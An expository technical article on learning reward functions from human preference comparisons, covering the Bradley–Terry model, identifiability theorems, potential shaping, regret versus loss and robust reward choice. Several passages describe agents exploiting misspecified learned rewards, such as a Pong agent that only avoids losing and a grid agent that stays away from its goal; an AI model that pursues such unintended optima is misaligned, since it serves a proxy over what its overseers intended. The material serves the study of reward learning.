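# Learning rewards from preferences: when the true reward can be recovered, and when low loss means low regret

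## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Reward learning from preferences is a machine learning method for training a system on a task whose goal is easier to recognise than to write down. People look at two of the system's outputs and pick the one they like better. After many such choices, a program fits a reward function, a rule that gives every output a number, so that the outputs people picked tend to get higher numbers. A second round of training then changes the system so that its outputs get higher numbers from this function. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as the standard way of aligning large language models with what people want.

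The theory assumes that a true reward, r*, underlies people's choices, though nobody observes it directly. Training produces a learned reward, r̂, which should resemble r*. How close the resemblance must be, and in what respects, depends on the purpose of r̂. People usually use r̂ to train a system, and a system that scores very high under r̂ may still do badly under r*.

### Policies, rewards and returns

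A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a task that unfolds in steps. At each step the process is in some state s, such as the positions of the ball and paddles in a video game. The agent (here a program) takes an action a, and the next state s′ is random, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The process is called "Markov" because, given the present state, the earlier history doesn't affect these probabilities. A complete description also includes a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

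The reward function assigns a number r(s, a, s′) to each transition, meaning each step from s to s′ by way of a. A policy, written π, is a rule of behaviour that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. A policy acting in the process produces a trajectory, a whole course of states and actions from a starting state onwards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call any finite stretch of a trajectory a fragment, and define the return of a trajectory or fragment as its discounted sum of rewards:

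G = r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps adds only about 0.35 to the return. Since both the policy and the process may involve chance, we judge a policy by its expected return J(π), the average of G over starting states, actions and transitions. An optimal policy maximizes J(π), and there may be more than one.

Language models are usually treated much more simply. The state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode then ends. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes such an environment, which presents a random customer prompt, takes a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. This is called a contextual bandit, and Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback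 from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, obtain it from the general case by setting the number of steps to one. Since there are no later rewards to discount, the return is just the reward r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. This setup ignores any effect of one response on the prompts that follow, which matters in a long conversation.

### From rewards to choices

People who compare the same two responses do not always agree, so the theory needs a rule that turns rewards into probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one:

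P(A preferred to B) = σ(r*(A) − r*(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ at t = 0. When two responses have equal reward, people therefore choose each one half the time, and the larger the gap in reward, the more reliably they choose the better one. When people compare fragments of behaviour instead of single responses, the return of each fragment replaces the reward.

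Take one prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. The model gives these probabilities:

- A over B: σ(1) = 0.731
- A over C: σ(2) = 0.881
- B over C: σ(1) = 0.731

So under the true reward, we should expect the second-best response to be preferred to the best in about 269 of a thousand comparisons between them.

Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect many justifications for this curve. Perhaps the easiest to follow comes from the statistician I. J. Good. It assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and this sum can hold for every triple only if each log odds is the difference between two scores, one for each item. Those scores are the rewards. In the example,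 the odds of A over B are 0.731 to 0.269, or about 2.72, which is e. The odds of B over C are the same, so the odds of A over C are e² ≈ 7.39, which again gives a probability of 0.881. Each additional unit of reward therefore multiplies the odds by e.

This restricts which probabilities the model can represent. Bradley (1982) notes in *Paired Comparisons* that t items form t(t − 1)/2 pairs, each of which could in principle have its own probability, while the model has only t − 1 free parameters. For ten responses, nine parameters determine all 45 probabilities. Human choices need not obey this restriction, though Bradley reported that the model usually fitted well in his experience of food and consumer testing.

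### The loss

To fit a reward one asks how well it would have predicted the choices. Write y⁺ for the response that a person chose and y⁻ for the one they rejected. The cross-entropy loss is

L(r̂) = −E[ log σ( r̂(x, y⁺) − r̂(x, y⁻) ) ],

where E stands for the average over comparisons and log for the natural logarithm. Each comparison adds a penalty that is small when r̂ puts the chosen response well ahead and large when r̂ puts it well behind. If r̂ places the winner one unit ahead, the penalty is 0.313; if it places the winner one unit behind, 1.313. Minimising this loss is the same as choosing the reward under which the observed choices were most probable, so statisticians call the result a maximum likelihood estimate.

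The loss is above zero even for the true reward. If people choose the first response in a pair with probability p and r̂ predicts q, the average penalty is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = p and still positive there unless p is 0 or 1. For the three responses, with each pair coming up equally often, the true reward has a loss of 0.510. A reward that gives all three the same number, and so predicts a probability of 0.5 for every choice, has a loss of 0.693. The useful measure is the excess preference loss, which is the loss of r̂ minus the loss of r*. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, apart from a constant, the loss is an average of Kullback–Leibler divergences (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another) between the real choice probabilities and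 the predicted ones. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data, so pairs that nobody compares have no effect on the loss.

Real comparisons are noisy to a similar degree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This is the rate at which two people agree, whereas the 0.731 in the example is the probability that one person chooses the better response. Two people who each independently choose the better response with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.607 for p = 0.731. If every pair had the same reward gap and the model held exactly, 72.6% agreement would correspond to p ≈ 0.84 and a gap of about 1.6.

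### Where the method came from

The statistical model is much older than its use in machine learning. Bradley came to the subject through taste tests, where there is no measuring scale and tasters tire if they have to judge many samples at once. His 1952 paper with Milton Terry included a small example in which two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets and disagreed about which was best. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess players in the late 1920s, and Hamilton and colleagues describe the 1952 paper as an independent rediscovery. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the method to modern reinforcement learning. Others had already learned rewards from preferences in small problems, often with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long,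 fitted a neural network to the choices with the loss above, and trained a policy on the predicted reward while comparisons were still coming in. With 700 human comparisons per task, their agents came close to agents trained on the real reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. With 900 comparisons, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no reward function. They also modified the model to assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one clip is far better than the other.

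### Fitting, recovering, acting well

It is easy to slide from "the reward model predicts people's choices" to "the reward model has found what people value", and from there to "a system trained on it will behave well". These are separate claims, and any one of them can be checked without settling the others. The excess preference loss measures the fit to the comparisons. Recovery of the true reward concerns the distance between r̂ and r* as functions. For the quality of the resulting policy the measure is policy regret:

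Regret(π̂) = max over π of J(π) − J(π̂),

where π̂ is the policy that comes out of training on r̂, and J is the expected return under the true reward r*. Zhu and colleagues use the same quantity under the name of sub-optimality. In the three-response example the best policy always answers A and earns 2, so the regret of any other policy is the probability that it answers B plus twice the probability that it answers C. It ranges from 0 to 2.

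Now suppose that training simply produces the policy that always gives the response with the highest learned reward. Four candidates for r̂ then compare as follows, again with all three pairs equally frequent:

| Learned reward of A, B, C | Loss | Response chosen | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.510 | A | 0 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.510 | A | 0 |
| 1.4, 1.5, 0 | 0.570 | B | 1 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.760 | A | 0 |

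The rewards 12, 11, 10 fit as well as the true ones, even though each is off by ten, because only differences enter the formula. This error is harmless. Christiano and colleagues normalized their learned rewards to have mean zero, noting that the comparisons don't determine the rewards' position. The last two rows show that a lower loss does not by itself mean a better policy. The reward 5, 1, 0 exaggerates the lead of A so much that it predicts the choices worse than a coin flip would, yet it yields a perfect policy. The reward 1.4, 1.5, 0 has a much lower loss but puts the wrong response on top, by a margin of 0.1.

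With three responses and equal weight on every pair, the difficulty goes away once the loss is close enough to 0.510, because only rewards with nearly the right gaps come that close. In larger problems, a low loss does not guarantee low regret, because a policy trained on r̂ tends to move towards whatever r̂ rates highly, and this may include behaviour that hardly appears in the comparisons. Christiano and colleagues observed this when they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. On the video game Pong, the fitted reward captured only part of the true one, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced volleys that repeated without end. Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that are linear in known features. The maximum likelihood estimate converges to the true reward if the error is measured along the directions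 in which the compared responses differ. But for any number of comparisons, there are problems in which the policy that maximises this estimate has an expected regret of at least 0.1. In both cases the data lack coverage, which means roughly that they contain too little of what the policy will go on to do.

Skalse and colleagues point out that one often does not need to identify the reward uniquely, because all the rewards that fit the data may lead to the same optimal policies. The added constant in the table is a harmless ambiguity of this kind. So is potential shaping, which changes the rewards of a many-step task without changing its optimal policies. Other ambiguities might not be harmless, and to tell them apart one has to know exactly which rewards are consistent with a given kind of comparison.

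Two questions remain. The first is what the comparisons would determine about the true reward if there were unlimited data, so that every choice probability in the data was known exactly. Real data are limited and the fit is never perfect, so the second is how good a policy is when it is trained on a reward whose loss is only small.

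## Which reward functions produce the same comparisons

Suppose we know the exact choice probability for every pair of behaviours that people could compare, with no sampling error or gaps in the data. Several reward functions may still fit these probabilities, and more comparisons of the same kind could not distinguish between them.

### When ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns the data the source would produce under it. For comparisons, f(r) is the complete list of choice probabilities under r. If f(r₁) = f(r₂), then r₁ and r₂ belong to the same group, so every possible reward falls into exactly one group. With unlimited data from r*, a sensible learning method finds a reward in the same group as r*, but the data don't determine which one.

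We can also group rewards by what we want to use them for. If the aim is to find the best policy, let g(r) be the set of optimal policies under r, and group together rewards with the same g(r). The ambiguity in the data is harmless when any two rewards that produce the same data also have the same optimal policies, so that f(r₁) = f(r₂) always implies g(r₁) = g(r₂). In mathematical terms, the partition of rewards by f refines the partition by g.

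In the earlier example with three responses worth 2, 1 and 0, the comparisons determine the rewards up to an added constant, which is enough to choose the best response. But suppose the system may also stay silent, which we know to be worth 0, and we want to know whether A is better than silence. The comparisons can't settle this, because the rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1, −2, −3 fit them equally well, and A is better than silence under the first set but worse under the second.

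Two general facts follow from this way of setting things up. Anything we can compute from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data, so no clever processing afterwards can separate two rewards with the same f. On the other side, the use may tolerate a great deal. Skalse and colleagues show that r₂ has the same optimal policies as r₁ exactly when some function Ψ of states satisfies

E[ r₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for all s and a,

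with equality for the actions that are optimal under r₁ and for no others. (The average is over the next state S′.) Here Ψ(s) turns out to be the best return achievable from s under r₂. The condition puts no limit on how much worse the other actions are, so a reward can be far from r* and still serve perfectly well for finding the best policy.

### Fragments of any length

Comparisons are most informative when people compare any two fragments, whatever their lengths and wherever they start. Suppose people prefer fragment ζ₁ to ζ₂ with probability σ(β(G(ζ₁) − G(ζ₂))). The positive number β measures how sensitive choices are to differences in return, so when β is small, people choose almost at random. The Bradley–Terry formula used so far has β = 1. For now we assume β is known, as Skalse and colleagues do.

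Call a transition possible if the process can really go from s to s′ when the agent takes action a. Theorem 3.8 of Skalse and colleagues states that these comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition exactly, and leave it free only on impossible ones. The proof compares a single step with an empty fragment, which consists of one state and no actions and therefore has a return of 0. If P is the probability that people prefer the step to the empty fragment, then P = σ(β r(s, a, s′)), and solving for the reward gives

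r(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log( P / (1 − P) ).

If β = 1 and people prefer the step 88.1% of the time, its reward is 2. No constant is left over.

This strong conclusion depends on people judging whether they would rather see a given step happen or nothing happen at all, which they are rarely asked to do. The formula also calculates the size of the reward from the rate of disagreement, which works only if the noise has exactly the assumed form. Skalse and colleagues point out both dependencies.

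### Whole trajectories and potential shaping

Suppose people compare only whole trajectories that begin in a starting state. By Theorem 3.9, their choice probabilities determine the reward up to two kinds of change. We can alter the reward of any unreachable transition, one that lies on no possible trajectory from a starting state. We can also apply potential shaping, provided the potential has the same value at all starting states.

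Potential shaping replaces r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where Φ is any function of states that equals 0 once the episode has ended. To see its effect on a fragment with n steps, add up the discounted changes:

G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term up to the last. This is a telescoping sum, and what remains is

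G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

γⁿΦ(sₙ) goes to zero as n grows, because γ is below 1 and Φ takes only finitely many values. The return of a whole trajectory is therefore G′ = G − Φ(s₀). If Φ has the same value k at all starting states, every trajectory's return changes by −k, so the differences between returns and the choice probabilities stay the same.

The ranking of policies doesn't change either, and neither does the regret of each policy. Every policy's expected return falls by the same amount, the average of Φ over starting states.

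Shaping can move reward to an earlier step without changing a route's return. In a small task, an agent can go left and then finish, with rewards 0 and 10, or go right and then finish, with rewards 2 and 5. With γ = 0.9, the left route returns 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right route returns 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5. If Φ is 10 at the left-hand state and 0 everywhere else, the reward for going left becomes 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the reward for finishing from there becomes 10 − 10 = 0, so the left route still returns 9.

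Comparisons of shorter fragments would distinguish the two rewards. Under the original reward, the last step on the left is worth 10 and the last step on the right is worth 5, so with β = 1 people prefer the left one with probability σ(5) = 0.993. Under the shaped reward, the same steps are worth 0 and 5, so the probability is 0.007. This is why Theorem 3.9 allows shaping but Theorem 3.8 does not.

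It remains to show that nothing else is possible on reachable transitions. Suppose r and r′ produce the same choice probabilities for whole trajectories. Then their returns differ by the same constant k on every trajectory from a starting state. For any reachable state s, fix an n-step fragment that leads to it from a starting state. The return of any trajectory that begins with this fragment is the fragment's return plus γⁿ times the return of the continuation from s. Between r and r′, the total return differs by k and the fragment's return differs by a fixed amount, so the continuation's return must also differ by a fixed amount, which depends only on s. Let Φ(s) be the continuation's return under r minus its return under r′. The reward for a single step from s to s′ is the return from s minus γ times the return from s′. Writing this out for both rewards gives r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

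If people only compare trajectories with the same starting state, Φ(s₀) cancels within each comparison, so the potential may differ between starting states. The best policy is still unchanged, for the same reason as before.

### One prompt at a time

Language models are usually in exactly this last situation, because the prompt is the starting state and people compare two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the learned reward is

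r̂(x, y) = r*(x, y) + b(x),

with a different constant b(x) for each prompt. The constant cancels from every comparison, so the data leave it completely free. In the language of shaping, the potential at the prompt is −b(x), and it is zero after the response.

A policy has no control over which prompts arrive, so adding b(x) to the reward changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount, the average of b(x), and leaves regret unchanged. But b(x) does matter when rewards are compared across prompts. If r̂ is 3 for an answer to a medical question and 1 for a poem, it does not follow that the answer is better than the poem, or that the system is better at medicine than at poetry. Nor do the comparisons justify a rule that keeps only the answers scoring above 2. People would have to compare answers to different prompts to fix the constants relative to one another.

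If β is unknown, the comparisons also leave the scale of the reward undetermined, because only the product of β and the reward enters the choice probability. For example, the rewards 2, 1, 0 with β = 1 give the same choice probabilities as 4, 2, 0 with β = ½. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, leave β out of most of their formulas because rescaling the reward has the same effect as changing β. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change which policies are best. But the scale does matter when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, because doubling the reward then has the same effect as halving the penalty.

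### Comparisons without noise

We learn more here from noisy judges than from perfectly reliable ones. If people always prefer the fragment with the higher return, we learn the order of the returns but nothing about the gaps between them. We could also work out this order from the noisy choice probabilities by checking which are above one half, so the perfectly reliable comparisons add no information.

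How much the order of fragments determines about the reward depends on the task, and Theorem 3.10 gives the two extremes. Positive scaling of the reward always preserves the order. At the other extreme, any change to the rewards of possible transitions that preserves the order of fragments must keep those rewards in the same order and keep zero rewards at zero. Otherwise, some comparison between two single steps, or between a single step and an empty fragment, would change.

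In some tasks, the comparisons determine the reward function up to scale. One example is a task with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Performing the first action twice returns 1 + γ, the same as performing the second action once, so people are indifferent between the two fragments. Any other reward function that produces the same comparisons must reproduce this tie, which fixes the ratio of the two rewards.

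Theorem 3.11 shows that three kinds of change to the reward never affect noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories: positive scaling, shaping with a potential that is equal at all starting states, and any change to unreachable transitions. There may be others, since Skalse and colleagues do not give a complete list.

Even perfectly reliable judges reveal the gaps if they compare lotteries, such as an even chance of two trajectories against a third trajectory for certain. Theorem 3.12 applies the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem, by which such preferences determine a utility up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. The reward is therefore determined up to exactly the three kinds of change just listed. The same ambiguity remains when people compare whole trajectories noisily and we do not know β.

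| What people compare | Noise | Changes that leave all comparisons the same |
|---|---|---|
| Any two fragments (3.8) | Bradley–Terry, β known | Reward of impossible transitions |
| Whole trajectories (3.9) | Bradley–Terry, β known | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; reward of unreachable transitions |
| Any two fragments (3.10) | None | Reward of impossible transitions; positive scaling; in some tasks, any change that keeps the order and keeps zero at zero |
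| Whole trajectories (3.11) | None | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; reward of unreachable transitions; positive scaling; possibly more |
| Lotteries over whole trajectories (3.12) | None | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states; reward of unreachable transitions; positive scaling |

### Where the best policy changes

Knox and colleagues call a model of choice identifiable if every reward that fits unlimited data has the same optimal policies as r*, which is a weaker requirement than recovering r* itself. Their setting is also more restrictive, because both fragments in each comparison have the same fixed length and the learner does not know γ. They show that, in this setting, comparisons based on return can fail in three ways.

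An agent can take a safe action with a reward of 0, or a risky one with a reward of +11 or −10, each equally likely. The risky action is better because its expected reward is 0.5. If winning gave +9 instead, the expected reward would be −0.5 and the safe action would be better. Judges without noise rank the outcomes the same way in both cases: winning, then playing safe, then losing. Comparing longer fragments doesn't help, because every reward after the first step is zero. A learner that settles on +9 when the true reward is +11 has a regret of 0.5, but the comparisons don't limit how large the regret can be. If the true reward for winning were 1,000, the same error would give a regret of 495.

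Asking people whether they prefer an even chance of the two risky outcomes to the safe one would settle the matter immediately. Bradley–Terry noise also settles it in principle, but may not help much in practice. With β = 1, people would wrongly prefer the safe outcome to the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. Telling a good gamble from a bad one would require detecting that difference. Fairly unreliable judges are much more useful for this purpose than nearly perfect ones. With β = 0.1, people would prefer the win 75.0% of the time if the prize is 11 and 71.1% if it is 9, and a few thousand comparisons would be enough to distinguish the two.

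The problem also arises without randomness. Knox and colleagues describe a deterministic task where one exit ends the episode immediately with a large penalty and another takes two steps with smaller penalties. Suppose the penalty for the immediate exit is 10. If each step of the longer route has a penalty of 4, that route is better (8 against 10), but if each has a penalty of 6, it is worse (12 against 10). Noiseless comparisons of single steps cannot distinguish these cases, because the immediate exit is the worst step in both. The same construction works for fragments of any fixed length.

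**Adding a constant c to the reward of every step** doesn't change comparisons between fragments of equal length in a task without discounting. Two fragments of n steps each gain nc, so every choice probability stays the same, and noise of a known form doesn't help identify the constant. The constant is harmless if all trajectories from a given state have the same length, but it may not be if the agent's behaviour determines when the episode ends. Knox and colleagues use a grid in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is then to stay away from the goal for as long as possible.

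They report that this happened in their experiments, where the usual model performed catastrophically in grid tasks of this kind unless they added a stopgap. They also suggest that it may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often make all episodes the same length.

This is consistent with Theorem 3.8, which leaves no constant free, because the theorem lets people compare fragments of different lengths. The proof uses lengths 0 and 1. Adding a constant c to the reward changes the return of the one-step fragment by c and leaves the other return unchanged, which alters the choice probability. Comparing fragments of two and three steps would also reveal the constant, but with equal lengths it always cancels. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens in general when fragment lengths are restricted, and the example of Knox and colleagues answers part of that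 question.

This suggests a fairly easy remedy, which is to include some pairs of clips with unequal lengths. It works only if people add up reward over a clip, because someone who judges a clip by its average reward would give misleading answers. Clips that run past the end of an episode can also help if we fix the reward after the end at zero, because the constant then applies to fewer of their steps.

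Potential shaping explains why adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't change the best policy in tasks that never end. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = −10 in every state, shaping adds 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 to each step. If the episode can end, Φ must be 0 afterwards, so shaping adds 10 to the last step. This equals the discounted value of getting 1 on that step and on every later step if the episode had continued. Adding only 1 to the last step leaves out this compensation, which gives the agent a reason not to finish.

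Comparisons of single steps don't reveal the discount factor γ, because the first reward in a fragment has weight 1. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now, or nothing now and 1.5 at the next step. Waiting is worth 1.35 if γ = 0.9 but only 0.75 if γ = 0.5, so the better choice depends on γ, even though the single-step comparisons are the same for both values. Two-step fragments can reveal γ, because the second reward is multiplied by γ. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by taking γ as given.

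Knox and colleagues point out that fine-tuning of language models uses fragments of length one. If the episode ends after a single response, there is nothing to discount and the ambiguity has no effect. It would matter if someone used the same reward to plan a whole conversation, where a clarifying question now can lead to a better answer later, because the comparisons would not determine how much weight to give the later answer.

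Knox and colleagues propose that people judge fragments by segment regret rather than return. Segment regret measures how far the decisions in a fragment fall short of optimal ones. They prove that unlimited comparisons based on segment regret determine the set of optimal policies.

### A different environment

So far the agent has acted in the same environment that produced the data. If we learn a reward in a simulator and use it on a real robot, some of the transition probabilities will differ, and a reward that was good enough in the simulator may not be good enough on the robot.

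Suppose a robot arm releases a block, which lands in a tray or on the table with equal probability. The true reward is 10 for the tray and 0 for the table, so releasing the block is worth 5 on average. The value of any policy in this environment depends only on such averages, so a reward of −126.25 for the tray and 136.25 for the table, which also averages 5, leads to the same optimal policies. If the arm is moved to a workshop where the block lands in the tray 90% of the time, the true reward averages 9 and the other averages −100.

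We could have used any number in place of −100. We have two unknown rewards and two equations, one for the average in the old environment and one for the average in the new. Two different probability distributions always give independent equations, so we can solve for the rewards whatever new average we choose. Theorem 4.2 generalizes this result. If a source of data determines only the average reward of each action, the learned reward may have any average in the new environment, for every state and action whose transition probabilities have changed.

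The theorem sets no bound on the size of the learned reward. If we know that both rewards lie between 0 and 10, the learned average in the new workshop must lie between 1 and 9, which still leaves it very uncertain. But if the probability of the tray had risen only from 50% to 51%, the average would lie between 4.9 and 5.1. An average of −100 after such a small change would require rewards of more than 5,000 in size.

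The result also requires rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, we cannot shift reward between the tray and the table, so this ambiguity disappears. We can assume such a reward in some tasks, but not here, because people care where the block lands.

Demonstrations are the main source of data with this weakness. An expert's policy shows how good each action is on average, but not how the value divides among the outcomes. Segment regret also depends on the reward only through such averages, so comparisons based on it have the same weakness. When people compare by return and see what happened, they prefer the tray to the table, which rules out the strange reward. Potential shaping is also harmless, since with the same γ it preserves the best policies whatever the transition probabilities are. The remaining problem is the reward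 of transitions that never occurred in the old environment. If no block could break in the simulator, no comparison involved a broken block, and the learned reward for breaking one depends entirely on how the learning method generalises.

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

The most direct way to narrow down the reward function is to collect another kind of data. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources distinguishes some rewards that the other can't, combining them is strictly more informative than using either alone. Often, though, we have to act on the data we already have.

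In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) present a method that plans a robot's movements while it learns a reward from comparisons. They don't claim to recover r*, and state their theory for a "proxy reward" that produces the same preferences. A guarantee of low regret under the proxy carries over to r* only if both rewards rank policies the same way, which depends on the kind of comparisons and on the task, as the examples above show. All episodes in their algorithm have the same number of steps, so the two rewards can at least differ by a constant per step without changing the ranking.

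Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object to picking an arbitrary member of the set R of rewards that fit the data. They also find the framework of Skalse and colleagues too coarse for this purpose, because it classes a problem as prone to failure whether the rewards in R differ slightly or enormously in their consequences. They propose to measure those consequences with L(r, x), the loss from choosing x if r is the true reward. Their robust choice is the x that minimises the largest value of L(r, x) over all r in R. This smallest worst-case loss also measures how uninformative the data are for the intended use, so one can decide whether it is low enough to go ahead.

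Suppose we know that losing the gamble gives a reward of −10 and that the prize for winning is between 0 and 20. An agent that always gambles could have a regret of up to 5, if the prize is close to 0. An agent that always plays safe could also have a regret of 5, if the prize is 20. An agent that gambles half the time has a regret of at most 2.5, which is the lowest worst-case regret of any policy. The best policy depends heavily on the assumed range. If the prize could be as high as 1,000, the policy with the lowest worst-case regret would gamble 99% of the time. Without an upper limit, every policy that ever plays safe would have infinite worst-case regret, so the approach needs a bound on the reward. Lazzati and Metelli assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

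Finding the robust choice can be hard, but the Rob-ReL algorithm does it for one family of problems, estimating how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences in expected return that fit the data and reports the midpoint, so the error is at most half the distance between them. In a small simulated test, a person called Alice had preferences over objects on a road, and the true difference between the two policies was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the possible values still ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so an arbitrary reward that fit the data could have been wrong by 1.64. Rob-ReL reported 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. Because the possible error is larger than the estimate, the output also shows that the feedback didn't establish which policy Alice preferred.

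Richer answers can also enlarge the set of remaining rewards. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people answer that two trajectories are incomparable, for instance because one is faster and the other safer. Each trajectory has several returns, one per objective. In their model, the tendency to prefer one trajectory depends on the sum of the differences in return across objectives, and the tendency to call the pair incomparable grows with the spread of these differences. They assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the comparisons are sufficiently varied.

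Unlimited data then determine the sum of the objectives, but not the individual objectives. With two objectives, we can recover both up to the scale of the conflict between them, but we cannot tell which is which, so a user who asks for 70% weight on safety and 30% on speed might get roughly the reverse. With three or more, infinitely many rotations of the objectives fit the data equally well. For example, differences of 2, −1 and −1 have the same sum and spread as differences of 1.73, −1.73 and 0, so a rotation can turn one set into the other.

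This affects policies less than it might seem. Drago and colleagues prove that the best policy for the sum of the objectives remains the best. They also show that policies found by weighting the learned objectives almost equally are Pareto optimal under the true ones, meaning no other policy can improve one objective without making another worse. This requires setting the model's conflict-sensitivity parameter at least as high as its true value. With three objectives and very unequal weights, the guarantee holds only approximately.

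## What support and continuity add

So far, we have assumed that people can compare any two behaviours of the permitted kind. Real data contain only a small share of the possible pairs. To draw conclusions about a pair that nobody compared, we need either a chain of comparisons linking its two behaviours or an assumption about the shape of the reward. Take one prompt with many possible responses, and suppose that people choose by the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1 and that we know the exact choice probability for each pair they compare.

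### Chains of comparisons

We can draw each response as a point and link any two responses that people compare. The log odds of people's choices between two linked responses give the difference in their true rewards. If a chain of links joins two responses, we can add the differences along it to get the difference between those two. In the earlier three-response example, comparing A with B and B with C is therefore enough to put A two units above C, even if nobody compares A with C.

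If no chain of comparisons connects two responses, the comparisons don't limit the difference between their rewards. Suppose people compare two short answers and two long answers with each other, but never a short one with a long one. Adding 5 to the rewards of both long answers doesn't change the choice probabilities for either pair. Comparisons therefore determine reward differences within each connected group, but a separate constant can be added to all the rewards in each group without changing the fit.

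The free constant for each prompt is a harmless example of this. A free constant between the short and long answers matters a great deal, because the policy has to choose between them. Adding one link between any short answer and any long one removes it. For ten responses, nine links determine all the differences if they connect all ten.

Inferring rewards through a long chain of comparisons depends heavily on the logistic curve being the right one. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, C to B 90% of the time, and C to D 70% of the time. Under the logistic curve, A's reward is 0.85 above B's, C's is 2.20 above B's, and D's is 0.85 below C's, so D is above A by 0.50. Another increasing curve might turn 70% into a gap of 1 and 90% into a gap of 1.5, which would put A above D by 0.5. If people had compared both A and D with B, the order would be the same under every increasing curve,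 because the response preferred to B more often must have the higher reward.

Zhu and colleagues use a matrix to express the role of connection, following 2015 work by Shah and colleagues. Let e_A be the vector with a 1 in the position of response A and 0 everywhere else. Each comparison of A with B contributes the matrix (e_A − e_B)(e_A − e_B)ᵀ, and the average of these matrices over all n comparisons is the graph's Laplacian, Σ. If half the comparisons are between A and B and half are between B and C, the rows of Σ are (½, −½, 0), (−½, 1, −½) and (0, −½, ½).

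To see what Σ measures, change the reward of each response y by some amount v(y). Then

vᵀΣv = average over comparisons of (v(A) − v(B))²,

where A and B now stand for the two responses in each comparison. This is the mean squared change in the reward gaps that people's choices depend on. It is zero exactly when v takes the same value at both ends of every link, and so the same value throughout each connected group. In a connected graph, the only change of this kind adds one constant to all rewards, and Zhu and colleagues exclude it by requiring the rewards to sum to zero.

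A graph can also be barely connected. If 99% of the comparisons are between A and B and 1% are between B and C, moving C's reward by one unit gives vᵀΣv = 0.01, compared with 0.5 when the two links are equally common. With unlimited data this makes no difference, but with limited data C's reward will be much less certain. The second-smallest eigenvalue of a graph's Laplacian, called its algebraic connectivity, is zero for a disconnected graph and small for a barely connected one. Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou (2020), in *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models*, show that this eigenvalue largely determines how fast the usual algorithms reach the best fit.

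### When no finite reward fits best

With a limited number of comparisons, there may be no finite reward that minimises the loss. Suppose people compare A with B ten times and choose A every time. If the learned reward for A exceeds the reward for B by d, the average loss is log(1 + e^(−d)). This is 0.313 at d = 1, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.000045 at d = 10, and it keeps falling as d grows.

The probability that A wins all ten comparisons rises with the true gap, from 0.731¹⁰, or about 4%, when the gap is 1 to about 94% when it is 5.

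Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a finite best fit exists and is unique, apart from the added constant, exactly when, however we divide the responses into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison, we can travel along the arrows from any response to any other. *MM algorithms for generalized Bradley-Terry models* (Hunter, 2004) gives simple conditions under which a family of fitting algorithms converges to this unique estimate, for the original model and many extensions of it.

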